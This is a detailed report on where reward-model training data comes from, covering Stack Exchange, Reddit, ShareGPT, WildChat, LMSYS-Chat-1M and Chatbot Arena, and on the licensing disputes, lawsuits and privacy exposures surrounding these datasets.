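The rights are much clearer for posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Everyone who posts there agrees to license the text under CC BY-SA. This licence allows commercial use, as CC-BY does, but it also requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. It is unsettled whether a reward model counts as an adapted version of the posts it was trained on.

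Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) has a formula for turning Stack Exchange votes into scores:

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Answers with a negative vote total score −1. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 + 1 = 4. An unaccepted answer with 12 upvotes also scores 4, because log₂ 13 is about 3.7 and rounds up, so the two cannot form a pair. With 30 upvotes, the unaccepted answer would score 5 and be preferred. Anthropic made 5.8 million training pairs this way, and another 1.1 million from Reddit comments in Pushshift's archive. It had no rule to account for posting time on either site, so early answers kept their advantage. The model trained on these pairs first, then on smaller sets of human judgements.

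Stack Exchange votes seem to make better training data than Reddit votes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each site. On RewardBench, a 2024 test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the Stack Exchange model reached 84.4% and the Reddit model 77.0%. On choices made by real chatbot users, the Stack Exchange model was right 62.8% of the time and the Reddit model 55.1%, where guessing would get 50%. This is discouraging for SHP but not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues did not describe a timing rule like Stanford's.

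Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained only on mathematics questions did about as well as one trained on the whole of Stack Exchange. This doesn't necessarily contradict Stanford's warning about unrelated subreddits, because that warning is about predicting another community's votes, whereas many of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used contain one response with a definite error. Their result suggests that a dataset can be useful for topics it doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence that a dataset can be useful for tasks it doesn't cover, because the mathematics forum and the rest of Stack Exchange both consist of questions and answers.

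Models trained on votes can also fail to learn that irrelevant answers are bad. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) describes a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes that scored irrelevant answers above AI-written answers grounded in relevant evidence. This is probably because both answers in a training pair respond to the same question, so the labels seldom penalise off-topic answers. More data may help. Wang and colleagues used up to 15 million pairs, and their models kept getting better at spotting irrelevant or subtly wrong responses.

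### Reddit starts charging, and suing

In April 2023, seven weeks after the date on Stanford's statement, Reddit announced stricter API terms. From June, the terms prohibited training AI models on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. Reddit also began charging heavy users of the API and cut off Pushshift's access. Even so, Source Cooperative, a data-sharing site, hosts an archive of Reddit posts and comments up to December 2025, with no licence specified.

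Researchers used to take Reddit posts for free, but Reddit now sells access to them. Fortune (2025) reported that Google, OpenAI and other companies pay to train on its users' posts. Users grant Reddit a broad licence when they post. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* discloses that the company had added an example of what the licence covers. In *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, Dr_Jeff (2026) quotes the current wording, which includes "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models".

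Customers who pay for Reddit data must connect to a system that notifies them when a user deletes a post, according to PPC Land. People who downloaded SHP get no such notice. The Stanford researchers left out comments from accounts that no longer existed, but if a user deletes one of the posts in SHP today, existing copies of the dataset will still contain it.

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025. It alleges that Anthropic has trained on Reddit content since December 2021, and that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes the claims. Reddit's evidence includes the 2021 paper with the vote-based preference pairs, according to Media and the Machine's *Reddit v. Anthropic*.

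Reddit's suit accuses Anthropic of breaking its User Agreement, enriching itself unjustly, interfering with Reddit's servers and its contracts with users, and competing unfairly. It does not claim copyright infringement. Reddit's users own the posts, and in the United States only a copyright owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, gives another reason in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*: copyright claims are harder to prove.

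Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court in March 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), she found that every claim involved something beyond copying, such as breaking a contractual limit on access. The ruling matters because fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims.

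The judge also wrote that Anthropic was bound by the User Agreement, but she relied on Reddit's allegations, and her order decides only which court will hear the case (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). As of late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer those allegations on the merits.

### What this means for data collected earlier

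If Stanford followed the API terms that applied when it collected the posts, Reddit's 2023 terms don't make that collection a breach. But this gives little protection to a company that downloads SHP, because Stanford never had a permission it could pass on. The users' copyright is also the same as it was before 2023.

An early date doesn't rule out a claim by Reddit either. Reddit's suit against Anthropic covers conduct going back to 2021, and Reddit argues that its User Agreement already prohibited commercial use without written consent. Stanford's researchers are in a better position because they were academics using the official API. A company that trains a commercial reward model on SHP doesn't have those advantages, though it can argue that it took nothing from Reddit's website and may never have agreed to Reddit's terms.

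Reddit would probably reject that defence. In October 2025 it sued the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi over posts taken from Google's search results. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) says it had told Perplexity that the ban on commercial use of Reddit data applied however Perplexity obtained it. A federal judge largely refused to dismiss the suit in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, and the case was still running in November. The ruling lets Reddit try to prove its claims, but it does not establish that Reddit's terms bind everyone who holds a copy of a post. Scraping search results is also very different from downloading a file that a university published years ago.

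The release date of Stanford's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, raises a further problem. The dataset has 4.8 million comparisons in 129 subject areas, drawn from both Reddit and Stack Exchange. The file history of Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023) shows that Stanford uploaded it in July 2023, when the stricter API terms were already in force, although Stanford may have collected the posts earlier. A cautious company could use only the Stack Exchange part, whose writers agreed to commercial use, and comply with CC BY-SA.

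## ShareGPT: scraped conversations and a doubtful public-domain label

ShareGPT was a website where people could publish their chatbot conversations for others to see. Unlike Reddit users, people typing into a chatbot generally don't expect strangers to read what they write, although some later choose to share it. In 2023 someone copied tens of thousands of conversations from ShareGPT, and the copy appeared on Hugging Face labeled as free for any use.

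Each prompt in the copied file has one response, which nobody judged, so the file is not a preference dataset. But compilers of preference datasets want prompts from real users, and several of these datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, contain some from ShareGPT.

### How a sharing tool became a dataset

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, people shared their conversations as screenshots. Two developers, Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston, wrote ShareGPT, a browser extension that copied a conversation to a web page and gave the user a link. Tey announced it on 5 December 2022, inviting people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations with one click". Within days, people had used it more than 4,500 times, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022). The most popular early pages included a five-paragraph explanation of the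 meaning of life and a Harry Potter text game.

The site also had a public page for browsing conversations and an API that listed them 50 at a time. According to the project's documentation, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the API listed the most-viewed conversations first by default, with an option to list the newest first. A scraper that kept the default setting would have collected the popular ones first.

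At least two groups took conversations through the API. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of university researchers, collected about 70,000 and used them to train a chatbot for around $300. They said they had no plan to release the data, and they limited their online demo to non-commercial use, subject to OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices.

The collection that spread is the other one, which an account called RyokoAI hosted on Hugging Face. It had about 52,000 conversations, and a later version has about 90,000. In *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, a copy of the larger version's card, the uploader writes that the conversations "were allegedly scraped by an anonymous user on 4chan", an anonymous internet forum. The uploader credits another anonymous post for the larger version.

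Papers report different sizes for the dataset, partly because they use different versions. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (Deng, Zhao and Huang, 2023) reports 87,957 usable conversations in the larger version, after discarding 2,708 in which ChatGPT never replied. Another common figure is 94,145, which *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) describes as "split data samples", so the figure probably includes pieces of long conversations counted separately.

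ShareGPT's developers disabled the listing in 2023, citing "excess traffic", and later abandoned the site. By then other people had the file. There are three different accounts of its licence. The ShareGPT project has an MIT licence, but that covers the extension's code. The Vicuna Team treated OpenAI's terms as a limit on how people could use their chatbot. The Hugging Face card lists the licence as CC0.

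### The argument for CC0

The uploader defends the CC0 label in two sentences. The argument also needs a premise that the uploader leaves out:

1. Nobody can hold copyright in the output of a machine-learning model, in the United States or in other jurisdictions.
2. OpenAI's terms don't apply, because people who download the dataset are not using OpenAI's service.
3. (Unstated) The dataset contains nothing else that anyone could own.
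4. Therefore anyone may use the dataset for any purpose.

Premise 1 is roughly right for the United States but too broad for other jurisdictions, as the Beijing ruling shows. It also doesn't account for responses that repeat the user's own writing, such as the firmer letter to Mr Okafor.

Premise 2 is plausible for someone who only downloads the file, but it is less helpful to the scraper, who may have accepted some terms.

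The card shows that premise 3 is false. The uploader writes in the summary that the conversations include "both user prompts and responses", and elsewhere lists ShareGPT's users among the people and systems that produced the text. Premise 1 has no bearing on what those users wrote.

Many of the users' messages are too short and simple for copyright to protect, such as the question that opens the card's sample record, "Are you familiar with the SAS programming language?" Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *ShareChat* that ShareGPT's user messages average 94 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, with a standard deviation of 626 tokens. A spread that wide means that some messages are very long, most likely because people pasted in documents, code or articles. Copyright is most likely to protect these long prompts, and the people who pasted them may not have owned them.

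CC0 is a waiver, so it is valid only if the rights holder makes it. The tenant could waive copyright in the letter, but an employer might have to waive it for a program that an employee pasted in, and a newspaper for an article. ShareGPT's developers could have licensed the prompts only if users had given them that right. The uploader and the 4chan user held no rights in other people's prompts. At most, they could waive a claim to the selection and arrangement of the collection, but saving whatever an API returns involves little selection or arrangement. The card lists "None" under "Dataset Curators", so it gives developers no one to ask about permission.

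The label would be odd even if premise 3 were true, because nobody would have rights to waive if nothing in the file were protected.

### The best case for using the data anyway

A company could still defend its use of ShareGPT by arguing that most of the responses are not protected by copyright in the United States, that many prompts are too short to protect, and that users chose to put their conversations on a public website with a slogan about sharing. The company never accepted OpenAI's terms. It could also argue fair use if it trained a reward model on the text without republishing it. Any one user is also unlikely to sue, because American authors must register a work before suing over it, and few people register their prompts.

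This is a respectable case, particularly for research, but the company could make the same case if the card listed no licence. The CC0 label adds only an anonymous person's opinion about the law, and it may falsely reassure someone who checks only the licence field.

Replacing ChatGPT's responses, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2, helps with OpenAI's terms. It doesn't help with copyright, because the responses probably had no copyright owner and the developer still keeps the users' prompts, which probably do have one.

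### Publishing a conversation, licensing it, and agreeing to training

Suppose the tenant clicks ShareGPT's button and sends the link to a sister. The tenant has published the conversation, in the sense that anyone with the link can read it, but has not licensed it. The sister may read the letter, but she has no general permission to reprint it or sell copies. The tenant also hasn't agreed to let a company train a model on it.

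A person can agree to publish a text, license others to copy it, or let a model train on it without agreeing to the other two. A novelist publishes a book without licensing anyone to copy it, and a ChatGPT user may let OpenAI train on a conversation without publishing it. Open Assistant's volunteers agreed to all three when they joined the project. In the published description of ShareGPT, the user clicks a button and gets a link, with no step for choosing a licence or agreeing to training.

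Researchers disagree about whether ShareGPT's users meant to publish their conversations. Deng and colleagues write that people who used the extension "willingly consented" to the collection and sharing of their conversations. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, write that users may not have expected the site to display their conversations to the public, and call the result a data leak. Neither team asked the users. The slogan and the browsing page support Deng and colleagues, but someone who only wanted to send a friend a link could easily have overlooked both. Even if Deng and colleagues are right, the users agreed to a public web page, not to a licence.

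OpenAI later offered a clearer choice. By 2025, a user creating one of ChatGPT's own share links could tick a box to make the chat "discoverable". The small print read "Allows it to be shown in web searches," according to The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*. Users who ticked the box agreed to have the chat appear in search results, but the wording did not cover copying it into a dataset or training on it.

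### Personal data and the 2025 exposure

The uploader of the ShareGPT dataset believed that it "should contain little or no personal information", because ChatGPT warned users not to submit any, but admitted not having checked.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues checked by running Microsoft's Presidio, a program that looks for names, email addresses and similar details, on the 50,496 conversations in the smaller version. It flagged about 30,000 of them. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged conversations and found users disclosing various kinds of personal information. They oversampled the conversations with the most flags, so the sample can't show how common such details are in the whole dataset. But the uploader's guess looks wrong even if Presidio flagged many of the 30,000 conversations by mistake.

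Some of the details were about other people. The tenant's letter naming Mr Okafor would have been one such case. The researchers also found users who revealed more and more about themselves because ChatGPT kept asking.

A larger exposure followed in the summer of 2025, when people noticed shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Google had indexed more than 4,500 of them, according to Fortune (2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reported that they included evaluations of job applicants, accounts of mental health problems, confessions of crimes and companies' private code. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" and stressed that users had to opt in twice, first by picking a chat and then by ticking a box (Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment”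 where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025)). Some users evidently did so without understanding who would be able to read their conversations. Three weeks later, chats with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, turned up on Google too.

After the links were removed from Google, they could still be found through the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages that had kept its own record of them. A security blogger used that record to retrieve 143,142 shared conversations from six companies' chatbots, and found passwords for cloud services among them. The pages from Claude gave the full name of the person who had created each link. The blogger's post, *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025), is now in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures. In it, the blogger concedes that the companies tell users their shared links are public,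 but thought most users would not have expected strangers to be able to find them.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. They objected to sharing it, whatever the content or purpose, and objected most when, as with the ShareGPT file, nobody had obtained informed consent or removed personal details.

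### What people chose to share

ShareGPT fills some gaps in commissioned and forum data because its users brought their own problems, pasted in their own material and asked follow-up questions. Half of the conversations that Deng and colleagues analysed had at least six messages, counting both sides, and the longest had 998. Programming was the most prominent topic in every version of the dataset, and business, contracts, writing and the news were also common. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* reports a conspicuous gap between these requests and the tasks in standard language-processing benchmarks. OpenAI had found a similar gap with its own customers' requests.

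English accounts for over 70% of the conversations, followed by Simplified Chinese, at about 6%, and Korean, then French and Spanish. The uploader expected the languages to be English and "other Western languages".

The dataset covers only the first months of ChatGPT, when many people were testing what it could do, and contains only conversations they thought worth sharing. If ChatGPT gave the tenant a decent letter, the tenant would probably send it to Mr Okafor without sharing the conversation, whereas a letter in the style of a pirate might have gone on ShareGPT. The requests are real, but their proportions are unreliable, so a developer can't use ShareGPT to estimate how often people want letters rewritten.

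ShareGPT is also an unreliable guide to what people share today. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell ShareGPT conversations from those in ShareChat, a newer collection of shared chats. They gave it only the users' messages, with obvious clues such as redaction marks removed, and it picked the right dataset 86.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

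The difference goes beyond topic. Suh and Chang also compared ShareGPT with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to be recorded. When they matched the two by task, topic, type of follow-up and length, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 83.2%. They can't say what causes the remaining difference, because the datasets also differ in date, users and collection method.

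These differences can carry over into models. Suh and Chang trained language models to imitate the users in each dataset, then had the imitation users bring 100 school maths problems to two chatbots. The larger chatbot solved 24.8% of the problems and the smaller one 14.4% with the imitation ShareGPT users, compared with 9.6% and 10.0% with the imitation WildChat users. A developer who used only the WildChat imitations would have concluded that the larger chatbot was no better. The experiment did not involve reward models, but it shows that two collections of real conversations can lead to different conclusions about the same systems.

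### ShareChat and sharetrawl

Yan and colleagues built ShareChat from the companies' own share links. They searched the Internet Archive for URLs with the same prefixes as shared conversations, opened each page in an automated browser, and saved the text. Another compiler has since extended their work in a dataset called *sharetrawl*, adding links found through forums, code repositories and the logs of security scanners. About 31% of the links in *sharetrawl* came from ShareChat's list.

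| | ShareGPT | ShareChat | sharetrawl (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | about 90,000 | 142,808 | 244,484 |
| Source | ChatGPT | five chatbot services | nine chatbot services |
| Period | December 2022 to mid-2023 | April 2023 to October 2025 | mostly 2023 to September 2026 |
| Licence | CC0 | CC-BY-NC | CC-BY-NC |
| Personal details | left in | removed by software | some left in |

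The ShareChat figure comes from the paper. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a language-filtered version, downloaded in August 2026, that has 129,584.

ShareChat is broader than ShareGPT, but 72% of its conversations come from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude. English makes up 61.8% and Japanese 18.0%, with every other language below 3%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people probably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. As evidence, they note that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user turns as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. The rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where users also agreed to recording, was 3.08%, so the evidence is weaker than the WildChat comparison suggests.

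Yan and colleagues present shared links as a way to avoid observer bias, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know researchers are watching. That is an advantage for research, but it exists only because nobody told the users that researchers would collect their chats. A university ethics board approved the collection, and the researchers took only pages that users had made public. By the distinction above, this shows that users published their chats, but not that they licensed them or consented to their use in training.

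Both successors come with more modest claims than the ShareGPT card. Yan and colleagues release ShareChat for non-commercial research and tell users to follow each chatbot company's terms as well. The compiler of sharetrawl states more explicitly that the licence "covers the compilation and our labels" and that the participants and the responding models wrote the conversations. The labels rate how harmful a conversation is, not which response someone preferred. This accurately describes what a compiler can license, so a researcher who complies with CC-BY-NC still has no permission from the people who wrote the prompts.

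Neither compilation is licensed for training a commercial reward model. Of the three labels, only ShareGPT's allows commercial use, and it has the weakest basis.

Sharetrawl also accepts removal requests from anyone who appears in a conversation or holds rights in it. The compiler removes the conversation at the next weekly update and erases it from earlier versions of the dataset. Researchers must apply for access and promise to delete any conversation the compiler tells them it has removed. ShareGPT has no such procedure, and no one controls its copies.

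The procedure helps only people who know they are in the dataset. The tenant's sister is more likely to remember the link than the tenant is, and Mr Okafor would have no reason to look. Sharetrawl stores the address of each shared page and often the public post where the compiler found the link. These records give it much better provenance than ShareGPT, but they also reduce the privacy of the people involved by making it much easier to work out who wrote a conversation.

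## WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Chatbot Arena: conversations logged with users' agreement

In 2023 two research groups built datasets from chatbot websites that were open to anyone who agreed to let the researchers record and release their conversations. Nobody had asked ShareGPT's users whether their conversations could go into a dataset. Users of the new sites got free access to models such as GPT-4, and the researchers got prompts that people had written for their own purposes. One of the sites also asked users to choose between two responses, so it produced preference labels as well as prompts.

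### What users agreed to

WildChat comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, and its university partners. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) say they offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for users' "affirmative, consensual opt-in" to the collection of their transcripts and request headers, the technical details a browser sends with each message. According to Ai2, the project ran two chatbots, one on GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, where people host small public applications. Neither required an account. By the end of April 2024, they had recorded a million conversations in 68 languages from roughly 200,000 IP addresses.

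The latest release, WildChat-4.8M, covers conversations up to 31 July 2025, including some with newer models such as OpenAI's o1. Despite the name, the public version has about 3.2 million conversations, because Ai2 keeps those flagged as toxic in a separate version for approved researchers.

The other group, LMSYS, was based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. Its website offered 25 models, including Vicuna, the chatbot trained on ShareGPT conversations. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or enter the Chatbot Arena, where two unnamed models picked at random answered the same prompt. Users had to accept terms of use that allowed the group to release their conversations and reserved the right to distribute them under CC-BY or a similar licence (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023). The dataset contains a million conversations from April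 to August 2023, in 154 languages and from 210,479 users, counted by IP address.

Users agreed to publication before they typed anything, which is a much better basis for a dataset than a ShareGPT link. The Arena's terms also indicated what sort of licence to expect. Some users no doubt accepted the terms without reading them, and as with ShareGPT, no user could agree on behalf of other people whose writing or names they pasted in.

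### How the Arena collects votes

Suppose the tenant pastes the letter into the Arena and asks for a firmer version. Two anonymous models each write one, the tenant votes for the second, and the site then names the models. The label comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so nobody has to guess what that person wanted, as InstructGPT's labellers did with customers' prompts.

In July 2023 LMSYS released 33,000 of these comparisons, covering 20 models and collected from 13,383 users between April and June. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (LMArena is the Arena's later name) argued that the votes were valuable because preference data is expensive. It cited an outside estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on Llama 2's preference data, none of which was public. Each record in the LMSYS release has an anonymised user ID, which HH-RLHF's records lack. Xu and colleagues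 used the IDs to train reward models for individual Arena voters, with only 25 labelled pairs from each voter in the main training set.

LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't include users' votes on responses. Almost half of its conversations are with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, whose responses soon looked dated. Zheng and colleagues considered the prompts valuable on their own because other developers could generate new responses to them.

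LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a larger release in 2025, of about 140,000 comparisons in over 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. The comparisons date from 17 April to 25 July, and during that period the site introduced an interface that lets people continue the conversation after voting. If someone votes for the second of two letters and then asks for a shorter one, the site draws two new models and gives both of them the winning letter as part of the conversation. After a tie, or a vote that both responses were bad, the site gives each new model the previous response from its own side.

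About 30% of the votes came after an earlier vote in the same session, and one session reached 118 votes. The prompts for these later votes include responses by models that are no longer taking part, which appears to affect the labels. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds, but the drop was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the previous winner had also been a Gemini model. Voters may be judging how well a response fits the earlier conversation as well as how good it is.

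Anyone training a reward model has to decide how to handle ties and "both bad" votes, because the standard Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner. Leaving them out is simplest, but it discards the information that some voters found neither response acceptable.

### What each licence allows

| Release | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | ODC-BY for the collection | ODC-BY for the collection; OpenAI's terms may also apply |
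| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS's own agreement | the same agreement, plus each model's terms |
| Arena comparisons, 2023 | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-NC-4.0 |
| Arena comparisons, 2025 | CC-BY-4.0 | each provider's terms |

Ai2 first released WildChat under ImpACT, its own licence for AI datasets and models, which restricted how people could use them. In June 2024 it switched to ODC-BY, including for copies that people had already downloaded. This allowed commercial developers to use the collection, although they still rely on the users' original agreement for the prompts. The responses all came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Nvidia avoided that problem in HelpSteer3 by using WildChat prompts and replacing the responses.

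The LMSYS-Chat-1M agreement allows commercial as well as research use, including the development of new models. But it forbids sharing the dataset with third parties or trying to identify the people in it, and LMSYS can require recipients to delete every copy. Anyone who uses a model's responses directly must also follow that model's terms. A company can therefore train a reward model on these prompts in private, but it would need LMSYS's permission to publish them in its own preference dataset.

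The 2023 Arena comparisons have the same licence split as PRISM, so they are just as hard to use for a commercial reward model. The 2025 release replaces the non-commercial licence with the terms of dozens of separate models. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry *Arena 140K* gives the number of models as 53 and lists the licence only as CC-BY-4.0. A developer who read only that entry could easily conclude that the licence covered the responses too.

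Nvidia was more careful, training a reward model on only a "commercially-friendly subset" of the 2025 comparisons, along with HelpSteer3 and some synthetic safety data (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model trained on the same mixture. Nvidia most likely chose the subset by checking which models had written the responses, since the prompts all have the same permissive licence.

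### Who finds a free chatbot, and what they ask it

Ai2 warns that WildChat's users are mostly developers or others connected with IT, because its chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a website for people who work with AI. Zheng and colleagues describe most LMSYS-Chat-1M users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured the difference by comparing WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort conversations by what the user wanted. By the end of their study period, in late summer 2024, requests to write something made up 55% of WildChat's conversations and 12% of Copilot's. Simple factual questions made up 17% of WildChat's and 49% of Copilot's. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled the small group who used Copilot on 26 or more days in six months.

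Copilot's prompts are skewed too, because it is attached to a search engine, which people use to look things up. OpenAI's early customers mostly wanted writing and brainstorming, which is closer to WildChat's mix. A developer whose customers write and program for a living might even prefer that mix. Still, the comparison is evidence against treating WildChat as a sample of what the public asks.

Programming also dominates LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues grouped the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics, and five of them, covering most of the questions, concerned coding and software. They excluded prompts longer than 1,536 characters, so the analysis omits requests with a long document pasted in, though the dataset includes them. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for browsing both datasets, describes WildChat as more creative than LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat has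 a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has a cluster about chemistry. In the 2025 Arena data, 26% of prompts involve coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics.

Some of the prompts were sent in bulk rather than in ordinary conversation. Two of the 20 topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain many near-identical prompts, which Zheng and colleagues think somebody submitted with a script. The problem is worse in WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in its later months, when users sent many prompts built on the same template, for tasks such as translation or picking out names in a text. They excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. Anyone who wants WildChat for its recent prompts will have to filter out the templated ones, or the reward model will be trained disproportionately on a few templates.

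People also visit the Arena to test models. LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity score reached 0.7, a threshold the analysts chose by reading examples. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no duplicate from an earlier day. Many of the rest were greetings, which made up 2.1% of all prompts, or favourite test questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". That question surged in August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

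Other duplicates came from one person giving the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day. These are useful because they show how one person ranks many responses to the same request.

The same analysis found that under 1% of Arena prompts matched a question in a popular benchmark. LMArena took this as reassurance that its leaderboard was fair. Training on the prompts could still cause contamination, since up to about 3,500 of the 355,575 may be benchmark questions. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may also contain benchmark questions.

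### Sexual requests and personal details

Ai2 suggests that not requiring registration for WildChat encouraged users to ask for things they might not ask for under their own names. LMSYS deliberately kept such conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M so that researchers could study them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations in that dataset, or about 5%, including 33,968 that were sexual. The true share is probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that the tool had missed.

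These prompts were more common with some models than others. Users sent flagged messages in about 3% of conversations with the default model, Vicuna-13B, and 23% of those with its larger version, Vicuna-33B. Vicuna-33B almost always complied, so perhaps people who wanted erotic stories chose it for that reason. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which explicit and adversarial prompts tend to come early.

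A reward model needs some harmful prompts to learn when a refusal is the better response. This collection has many sexual prompts but only 863 conversations that the tool flagged for self-harm, where a bad response could matter much more. Votes on harmful prompts are also unreliable, because Arena voters tend to dislike refusals.

Both projects tried to remove personal details. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mr Okafor's name would probably have been replaced with a numbered placeholder. Suh and Chang found name placeholders in 28.2% of the LMSYS conversations they sampled, but redaction marks in only 0.8% of those from the million-conversation WildChat release. The filters must have worked very differently, since people surely did not mention names 35 times as often on one site as on the other. The LMSYS filter may well have removed the names of celebrities and fictional characters too, which would leave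 prompts that no longer make sense.

WildChat's filter missed many personal details. Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in 2024 that such details appeared in 48% of its translation requests and 16% of its code-editing requests, where people paste in whole documents without thinking about what they contain. WildChat also publishes each user's country, state and a scrambled version of their IP address. Researchers use these to link one person's conversations, and a stranger could do the same. Someone who never gave their name might still be recognisable from twenty conversations about their job, town and health.

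### How far the collections differ

Suh and Chang's classifier, which could tell ShareGPT from other shared or logged chats, also shows how little these collections resemble one another. The researchers took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, used a language model to turn each user's messages into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier to guess the source from the numbers. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. Telling two datasets apart was easier:

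| Pair | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| WildChat-1M and WildChat-4.8M | 62.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and the 2025 Arena comparisons | 77.4% |
| WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% |
| ShareGPT and the 2025 Arena comparisons | 85.6% |
| The 2025 Arena comparisons and HH-RLHF | 96.5% |

The datasets in the second row differ even though both come from the same website, two years apart. Either the users had changed or the models had changed what users asked, so a developer who trained on the 2023 prompts in 2025 would have been preparing for different requests.

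The datasets differ mainly in what people write, especially in their first message. When the classifier had to tell WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat apart, it scored 72.5% with all the user turns, 68.8% with only the first, and 36.4% with just the number of turns, which is barely better than guessing. Matching LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT on topics, tasks and length lowered accuracy only a little, to 77.4%, as it had with WildChat and ShareGPT.

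HH-RLHF, whose prompts came from paid crowdworkers, differed most from the other datasets. Suh and Chang trained a language model to imitate HH-RLHF's users. It predicted HH-RLHF messages it had not been trained on very well, but it predicted messages from every other dataset worse than any of the other models compared. Suh and Chang suggest that the crowdworkers' prompts may be formulaic, which would fit the artificial task.

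A developer could use such a classifier before buying or collecting any data. The more easily it separated two datasets, the worse a model of one dataset's users predicted the messages in the other. The correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the language model. Suh and Chang did not test whether the ease of separation also predicts how well a reward model transfers.

### WildReward: taking labels from what users say next

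WildChat has no votes, but its users often reveal in their replies what they thought of a response. Suppose the chatbot rewrites the tenant's letter and the tenant replies, "You left out that I've already written three times." Nobody had to pay for that feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such replies.

Most replies contain no judgement. In a sample of 10,000, an open-weight OpenAI model called gpt-oss-120b classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. People who are satisfied generally move on to the next request. Peng and colleagues therefore built their labels in stages:

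1. The model sorted each reply into one of five categories: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement (such as an interested follow-up question) or explicit satisfaction. When in doubt, it chose neutral.
2. If a neutral reply closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it, the researchers counted it as positive too. This added about 12,310 positive examples.
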